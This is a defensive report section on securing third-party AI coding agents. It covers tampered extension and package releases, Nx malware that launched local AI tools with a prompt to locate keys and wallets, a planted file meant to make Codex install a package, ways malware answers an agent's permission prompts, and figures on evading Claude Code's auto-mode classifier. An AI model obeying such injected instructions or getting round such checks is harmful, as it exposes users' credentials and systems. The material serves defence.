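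On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace delivered altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. They were available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected up to 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes an analysis of the code by the security company Phorion. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for logging in to the machine, opened a tunnel to the attacker's server and set itself to start again after a reboot. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like secrets.

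On most machines, the operating system prevented the worst outcome, which was the attacker logging in remotely. This required the machine's remote login service to be running, and the extension usually lacked the administrator rights needed to turn it on. Cursor removed the altered versions, had the attacker's server taken offline, and rebuilt the marketplace. Uninstalling the extension doesn't remove the startup entries, so affected users also had to clean their machines.

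Phorion first named the wrong marketplace, Open VSX, and corrected the error on 31 October, according to menow.fr's *Claude Code : deux versions piégées sur Cursor*. A deployer who acted only on the first report could have checked the wrong machines.

The attack began with a key that Cursor had given to Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for it. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attacker used the exposed key to copy records of coding-agent sessions. Some of these records contained passwords, which gave access to Cursor's internal tools. The attacker later used a stolen internal credential to place the altered extension in the marketplace's cache. Passwords that reach a model provider during ordinary work can therefore contribute to an attack on other users.

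The extension appeared under its official listing, so checking the publisher's name wouldn't have helped. A hash or signature obtained directly from Anthropic would have exposed the change, but a hash from Cursor's marketplace might not have. As with Amazon Q, only a sandbox around the whole editor would have covered the extension. A sandbox that blocked writes outside the project would have prevented the attacker's code from adding the login key or the startup entries.

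### Nx and the agents already installed

In the Nx attack, by contrast, the attackers altered ordinary software and then tried to use agents that victims already had. Nx is a JavaScript build tool with about 6 million installations a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions on npm. Strumpflohner says in *S1ngularity* that they were available for four hours. The advisory reproduced by Miggo gives a later removal time for two related packages, apparently the next morning.

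The compromised Nx packages ran a script after installation that searched for secrets and tried to use local AI tools, including Claude and Gemini. It uploaded the results to public repositories through the victim's own GitHub account. Semgrep's *NX Compromised to Steal Wallets and Credentials* reproduces part of the script's prompt, which told the agent to list the locations of files such as private keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Because much of the search logic was in the prompt, malware scanners had less recognisable code to detect.

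The attackers created repositories in more than 1,000 GitHub accounts, according to Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. Two days after the first attack, StepSecurity reported a second wave that used the stolen credentials. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* reports that the attackers made at least 6,700 private repositories public.

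Malware that starts an agent acts as its host, so it chooses the launch options and can answer the agent's permission requests. The editor's sandbox doesn't confine this copy of the agent, because the editor didn't start it. A deployer can reduce the risk by installing the agent and storing its login only inside a virtual machine, so malware elsewhere on the computer has no agent to start.

Nx's developers could tell from the missing provenance that the packages hadn't come from their build system. But npm doesn't reject packages without provenance, so users could still install them. Nx has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens and now requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor.

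Snyk lists an April 2026 version of the Shai-Hulud worm as the first to use Claude Code's settings file to remain on a machine. NVIDIA's requirement to block writes to agent configuration addresses this method if the block also covers the process that installs packages.

*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a text file in a Downloads folder that was written to persuade OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package. A permission request could have helped, because only the model was at risk of being misled.

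### The incidents compared

Every entry in the table is an inference unless marked "reported". The last column assumes the deployer waits one day before installing any new release.

| Altered release | Would a signature or provenance check have failed? | Would a permission request have appeared? | Would a sandbox have limited the harm? | Would a network rule have limited it? | Would a credential broker have limited it? | Would a delay have avoided it? |
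|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | No, AWS built it from the official source | Not for the extension; possibly for commands run by Q Developer CLI | Only a sandbox around the whole editor | Not for commands sent to permitted AWS addresses | Only by restricting what the credentials allowed | Unknown, since AWS doesn't say how long it was available |
| Cline 2.3.0 | No, earlier releases apparently had no provenance either | No | Yes, if installation took place inside it | No, the unwanted software also came from npm | Not relevant, since it stole no credentials (reported) | Yes |
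| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Probably not, but a comparison with the source would have failed | No | Yes, by hiding files | Yes, by blocking the attackers' address | Yes, unless the affected LiteLLM gateway was the broker | Yes |
| Tensorlake package | Unknown | No | Not Tensorlake's own (reported); yes, if installation took place inside another | Yes, if it allowed only approved addresses and none could receive stolen data | Yes, for keys stored elsewhere | Yes |
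| Claude Code extension from Cursor | Yes, with a hash or signature from Anthropic | No | Only a sandbox around the whole editor | Yes, if it covered the editor | Partly, by leaving fewer keys for an attacker who logged in | Yes |
| Nx packages | Yes, provenance was missing (reported), but npm didn't block them | No, the malware could answer for the user | Yes, if installation took place inside it | No, if GitHub was a permitted address | Partly, but a proxy might have attached the user's GitHub token to the upload | Yes |

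Permission requests offer little protection because the added code ran during installation or as soon as a program loaded. A sandbox offers more, but only if the deployer also runs installation and editor extensions inside it.

Waiting a day before installing new releases would have avoided every compromised release whose period of availability is known. PyPI suggests waiting three days and describes settings that make Python's installers ignore releases newer than that. Waiting also delays security fixes, unless the deployer makes exceptions for them, and it works only if somebody discovers the problem in the meantime. PyPI relies partly on researchers who scan new packages, so discovery doesn't always depend on the first people to install a release.

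The results for provenance would look better if more publishers used it. After their incidents, Nx, Cline and LiteLLM all moved towards publishing with short-lived credentials tied to their build systems. This would stop someone from repeating the Cline attack with an old token, but not an attack like the one on Amazon Q, where the malicious code was already in the source.

Provenance also did not expose the malicious TanStack packages of May 2026, when hostile code ran inside the real build. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that StepSecurity described their provenance as Build Level 3. SLSA disputes that grade because the build service lacked the required isolation.

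Short-lived credentials also depend on the registry that accepts them. In October 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reported a weakness in Trusted Publishing, the npm system that Nx had adopted.

### How the attacks came to light

These incidents aren't enough to estimate how often attackers compromise agent releases, which would require the total number of releases and a reliable check of each one. Researchers and journalists also pay more attention to well-known products, so a similar attack on a little-used agent might go unreported.

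Most of these attackers also made mistakes or did something conspicuous. The malware in LiteLLM crashed a computer, the code in Amazon Q contained a syntax error, Cline's attacker installed an unrelated program, and the Nx malware published its results on GitHub. A more careful attacker could add code that acts only on certain companies' machines or waits several months. Delaying installation by a few days or running a short sandbox test would probably not expose such code.

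Some vendors checked for earlier tampering. Cline compared every npm package it had published between 21 December 2025 and 17 February 2026 with the source, and found no other unauthorised release. LiteLLM had outside researchers review its last 20 releases, and they found none either. Comparing packages with their source can't reveal harmful code in the source itself.

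## How deployers manage the trust that remains

A deployer who has sandboxed an agent, limited its credentials and checked its origin still has to assume, for example, that the publisher is honest and that the release contains no undiscovered flaws. These assumptions are the deployer's residual trust. No deployer can eliminate them all, but a deployer who writes them down can decide about each one separately.

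### A procedure for one agent

1. List everything the agent can reach, including files, credentials, network addresses, tools, and the people and systems that will act on its output. Settings files can be wrong, so the list should come from a test run inside the agent's sandbox.
2. For each item, write down what limits the agent's access and whether that limit is cooperative or external.
3. Write down what still has to be true for the access to be harmless. "The agent is secure" is too vague to decide about. "The agent program obeys the rule against reading customer records" is specific enough.
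4. Reduce, accept or refuse each assumption. To reduce one, the deployer adds a control so that less depends on it. To accept one, somebody with the authority to bear the loss agrees to it in writing until a set date. To refuse one, the deployer removes the access or doesn't use the agent for that task.

Suppose Ana's web shop now has several developers and is considering an external coding agent. The details and figures in this example are invented.

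| What the agent can reach | Current limit | Type of limit | Assumption left | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's source code | The sandbox blocks writes elsewhere | External | The agent doesn't write hidden flaws | Reduce: a developer reviews each change |
| The model provider | The proxy blocks other addresses | External | The provider keeps the source code confidential | Accept for one year |
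| An export of customer records in the project folder | The agent's settings forbid reading it | Cooperative | The agent program obeys the setting | Refuse: delete the export |
| The live web shop | The agent asks before deploying | Cooperative | The agent always asks, and somebody reads the request | Refuse: remove the agent's right to deploy |
| Twelve credentials, each valid for 90 days | None | None | Nobody steals a copy | Reduce: supply one token, valid for an hour |
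| New versions of the agent | The agent's updater checks the publisher's signature | Cooperative | Nobody has tampered with the publisher's releases | Reduce: pin the version and delay updates |

An external limit can still leave the shop relying on a serious assumption, as the first row shows. It also matters whether the shop can undo the harm. A backup can restore deleted source code, but nobody can recall customer records once they have leaked, so Ana refuses that risk even if a leak seems unlikely.

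A decision holds only for the setup Ana examined. She has to repeat the procedure if the agent gets a new tool server, if it starts handling a new kind of data, or if its publisher changes how the agent asks for permission.

### Counting credential-hours

The change to the agent's credentials can be expressed as a number. Multiplying the number of credentials by the hours for which each is valid gives credential-hours:

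12 credentials × 90 days × 24 hours = 25,920 credential-hours

1 token × 1 hour = 1 credential-hour

This is the total time that stolen copies of all the credentials would keep working if a thief took them when they were new and nobody revoked them. Fast revocation also shortens that time. If Ana revoked all 12 credentials a day after the theft, the thief would have had 12 × 24 = 288 credential-hours.

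Credential-hours don't measure how likely a theft is or what each credential allows, so the figure doesn't mean that the agent with one token is 25,920 times safer. A one-hour token that can delete every repository is more dangerous than 12 long-lived keys that can only read public documents. An automated attack may also need only a few seconds of a token's one-hour lifetime.

An attacker who controls the running agent can use each new token as it arrives. Over 90 days of continuous work, the host would issue 2,160 one-hour tokens. Storing a refresh token valid for 90 days beside the short-lived one adds 2,160 credential-hours. Counting credential-hours works best for comparing two setups of the same agent with the same permissions.

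### Approval, updates and review

Most of the other practices for reducing residual trust come from ordinary software management. Each lets the deployer rely less on a particular assumption but has drawbacks.

| Practice | Assumption it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved agents | Every employee can judge a publisher | Reviews take time, and impatient employees may ignore the list |
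| Pinned version with delayed updates | The newest release is sound | Security fixes also arrive later |
| Internal mirror, a company server with approved copies | The public registry will keep supplying the same file | Somebody has to run the server and import each update |
| Disposable machine | Earlier sessions left nothing harmful behind | Each task starts more slowly and without saved context |
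| Separate rights to propose and apply changes | The agent won't make a harmful change by itself | Work waits for a second person or process |
| Review of output | The agent's work contains no hidden flaws | Reviewers spend time and still miss subtle flaws |
| Logs outside the agent's reach | The agent reports truthfully on what it did | The logs need storage and may contain sensitive data |
| Plan for revocation and removal | Somebody can stop the agent quickly and completely | Staff have to keep the plan current and practise it |

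Each entry on the approved list should give the agent's name, download source, version and hash, its sandbox settings, the data it may handle, and the date of its next review. A host can refuse to start any agent that doesn't match an entry, but an employee may still be able to start one from a terminal, so the company also needs controls on the computers themselves.

A mirror should import a release only after someone has approved it. Some mirrors fetch any package on request, so they would pass on a malicious release as quickly as the public registry would. The company should also decide in advance who can exempt an urgent security fix from the waiting period.

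Deleting a machine after each task removes malware and any injected instructions that the agent saved there. It doesn't undo a push to a repository or retrieve data that has already left the machine. If the agent's notes or caches carry over to the next machine, any malware or injected instructions in them carry over too.

Reviewers should read the change itself, not just the agent's summary of it. Build scripts, package lists, hooks and agent settings need particular attention because other programs may run or apply them automatically. Tests also run code the agent wrote, so they should run on an isolated machine without secrets. A second model can help find errors, but the text it reviews may contain instructions aimed at it.

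The proxy, the operating system and the remote services can each send their logs to a server where the agent's account has no rights. The agent's own transcript is still useful for working out why it did something.

### Stopping and removing an agent

For an agent on the deployer's own machines, a workable order is as follows.

1. Disconnect the machine. As the Tensorlake malware showed, revoking a stolen token first can trigger further damage.
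2. Stop the agent and every process it started, and save a copy of the disk for investigators.
3. Revoke every credential the agent could have read, and check that the old ones no longer work.
4. Look for anything it left elsewhere, such as code branches, scheduled jobs, new login keys, or notes that other agents read.
5. Rebuild the machine, then test the sandbox, proxy and logging before restarting any agent.

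When an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the deployer can't disconnect the machine, so it has to start by revoking the agent's access. The deployer should also withdraw any permission the agent has to connect to other services, and ask the vendor to delete stored source code and conversations.

### What to ask a vendor for

Some assumptions concern things that only the vendor can observe or change. A contract can give the deployer information and a claim for compensation, but it can't prevent a harmful action. An agent that someone starts from an editor may involve an agent publisher, a model provider and the author of an adapter, and a contract with one doesn't bind the others. If a volunteer maintains the adapter, the deployer may have nobody to sign a contract with.

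Many vendors can supply reports from outside security auditors. The deployer should check whether a report covers how the vendor builds and releases the agent program, because an audit of the vendor's cloud service may leave that out.

Deployers also need notice of changes to the model, the agent program or its default settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews tool calls in place of the user. Users who had pinned another default kept it, and administrators can turn auto mode off through managed settings.

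Deployers who had listed "the agent asks before running commands" among the behaviors they still had to trust had a week to notice that the agent would stop asking. Anthropic gave enterprise customers more time and promised to notify their administrators first. Other deployers can ask for a minimum notice period and the right to keep the old settings or model for a while.

The contract should state how many hours the vendor has to notify the deployer of an incident, whom it must contact, and what it must disclose, such as the affected versions and when they were available. Audit rights let a customer or its auditor inspect the vendor's records and controls. Large customers are the most likely to get these rights, and smaller ones may have to settle for a shared audit report.

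Liability terms determine who pays for a loss. Open-source licences usually exclude liability, while commercial contracts often cap it. If there is a cap, the deployer should compare it with the largest loss it could suffer. Compensation also depends on evidence, and Lampson noted that a leak seldom leaves any. Logs from the deployer's own proxy may be the only record of what an agent sent.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

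The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, gives deployers some of these protections without a contract by setting security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain problems since 11 September 2026.

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. Manufacturers submit these reports to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, through a platform that is now live (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for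 actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for this. An incident counts as severe if it has put, or could put, malicious code into a product or a user's systems. Compromised agent releases like those of Cline and LiteLLM seem to fit this definition, if the product is within the Act's scope.

The reporting duty also covers products already on the market before December 2027. The Act's other requirements apply to these products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the reporting duty continues even after the manufacturer stops supporting a product.

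From December 2027, several of these requirements will help deployers of agents:

- Manufacturers must take care that third-party components, including free open-source ones, don't compromise the product's security.
- They must keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the product's direct dependencies, but they don't have to give it to users.
- They must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter.
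- They must provide security fixes separately from new features where this is technically feasible.
- Where automatic security updates are on by default, users must be able to turn them off or postpone them.

Releasing security fixes separately from new features would make it easier for deployers to delay the features without missing urgent repairs. But a deployer who pins an old version can't count on fixes for it. If a manufacturer has released a substantially modified version, it is allowed to fix only the latest one, as long as users can move to it free of charge and without extra costs for their systems.

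Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, and open-source stewards (organisations that support open-source projects without selling them) are exempt from the fines.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the Commission adopted in July, explains that the Act applies to software that users install or otherwise receive, but usually not to software that runs remotely as a service. An agent that runs only on a vendor's servers would therefore usually fall outside the Act. Remote processing counts as part of an installed product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to perform a function, so the Act could cover the model service behind an installed agent if the same company provides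 both.

The rules for manufacturers generally don't cover free open-source software unless its publisher uses it to make money from other products or services. They could therefore apply to free agent programs that bring in customers for a paid model. The Commission's guidance isn't legally binding, and courts could decide differently.

The reporting duty doesn't cover an ordinary change of model or default settings. A deployer who wants notice of those still needs a contract.

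### Guidance from NIST and OWASP

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, with minimal, temporary and revocable access, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, so a deployer can't yet buy a product that does.

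NIST also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the document's technical advice, including single-use machines, a monitored gateway with a strict list of permitted addresses, and ways to stop an agent quickly. The agencies also recommend a policy for shutting agents down when monitoring fails, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

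The advice concerns "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. National Law Review notes that this definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model. A deployer of third-party agents also has to plan for those, and can use much of the same advice.

Reporting control incidents to NIST and the NSA is also voluntary. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the document leaves victims dangerously exposed.

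More detailed controls may follow. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposes sets of security controls for particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that NIST also launched a broader programme on agent standards in February 2026. The law firm Pillsbury expects this work could influence purchasing requirements, checks on vendors and the expectations of financial supervisors.

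The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten main security risks for agent applications. OWASP (2025) includes supply-chain vulnerabilities as risk ASI04 and emphasizes tools and other components that agents load while running. An inspection before installation can miss such components. OWASP uses the Amazon Q incident as an example of a different risk, tool misuse, although the malicious code arrived through a normal release. The list is therefore more useful for finding assumptions than for sorting incidents into separate kinds.

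### Strict isolation or monitored access

Security teams disagree about how much access an agent should have. Some would isolate it strictly and open each route only when a task needs it, while others would give it broad access and rely on automated checks and logs to catch harmful actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* argues that sandboxing is safe but takes a lot of maintenance, because each new capability needs configuration. There is now considerable evidence that people stop reading permission prompts, which were supposed to allow broad access under human supervision.

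Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier figure. Many users also avoid prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had created a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

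Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command during coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers. The command was rejected by 143 testers, or 13.6%, while auto mode's classifier blocked it in 937 cases, or 89%. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. But approval fatigue would explain the decline within sessions, which is hard to explain by low stakes alone. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber had already argued, based on the 93% figure, that human approval isn't working as a meaningful safety control.

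The classifier has limits too, and missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with attacks designed to get past it, and the classifier missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had improved it. In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so most of the protection in that test came from the models.

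The evidence on productivity is weaker. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at business customers submit about 25% more pull requests. People who choose auto mode may differ from those who don't, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work. The comparison also doesn't measure how sandboxing affects productivity, because an agent can use auto mode inside a sandbox.

Anthropic's results support replacing routine prompts with an automated check, but they don't show that a check can replace isolation. The check, auto mode, is part of the vendor's own system, so it is a cooperative control. A sandbox limits the damage if the program skips the classifier, and the classifier can catch mistakes that the sandbox allows.

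People may also review better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plans are probably rejected over design rather than safety, but the difference still suggests that reviewing a plan or a finished change is a better use of reviewers' attention than reviewing every command.

### Three deployments

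The right balance depends on what the deployer could lose and how much work it can put into controls. The table lists a reasonable arrangement for each of three cases.

| | Hobbyist's laptop | Software company | Regulated institution, such as a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | A virtual machine with a copy of one project | A disposable container or virtual machine for each task | A disposable virtual machine on a separate network |
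| Credentials | One limited token, with a spending cap | Short-lived tokens through a proxy | Short-lived tokens through a proxy, with separate approval for sensitive systems |
| Updates | Wait a few days | Approved versions from an internal mirror | Approved versions from an internal mirror, after security tests |
| Review | The hobbyist reads the changes before using them | A developer reviews each change before merging | An independent reviewer approves, and another person deploys |
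| Logs | The proxy's log, if there is one | A central server | A central server, with records kept as long as the rules require |
| Vendor terms | Standard terms | Notice of changes and incidents | Also audit rights, negotiated liability and an exit plan |
| Assumption to accept | The model provider keeps the project confidential | Reviewers catch most serious flaws | Vendors meet contract terms that the bank can check only occasionally |
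| Access to refuse | Email, banking and saved passwords | Direct changes to live systems | Customer data, unless the bank has approved that use |

A hobbyist has no bargaining power and nobody to run a mirror or central log server. A virtual machine without personal files gives the most protection for the effort, because it still works if the agent is malicious. If the project is public, its confidentiality hardly matters, and the main remaining risk is running the agent's code outside the virtual machine.

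A software company has more at stake, but would lose much of the benefit of using agents if its developers had to approve every command. Some companies let agents work alone, then review the results themselves. Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their pull requests in the morning, according to Anthropic. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams. These are a vendor's customer stories, so they show what is feasible but not how often these practices go wrong.

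A bank also has to show its supervisors how it controls its suppliers. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial institutions' contracts with technology providers to include terms on help during incidents and, for critical functions, rights of access and audit. Orrick reports that the Commission may publish guidance on how DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act fit together. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, includes its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in an AI governance framework. The list gives banks a shared vocabulary for the risks.

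A bank may therefore have to reject an agent that would suit the software company. If an unpaid developer maintains the agent's adapter, for example, nobody can offer the bank audit rights or incident notice. The bank could maintain the adapter itself, pay a supplier to support it, or choose another agent. It could also limit the agent to public code and invented test data, so that a failure would not affect customers or critical services.
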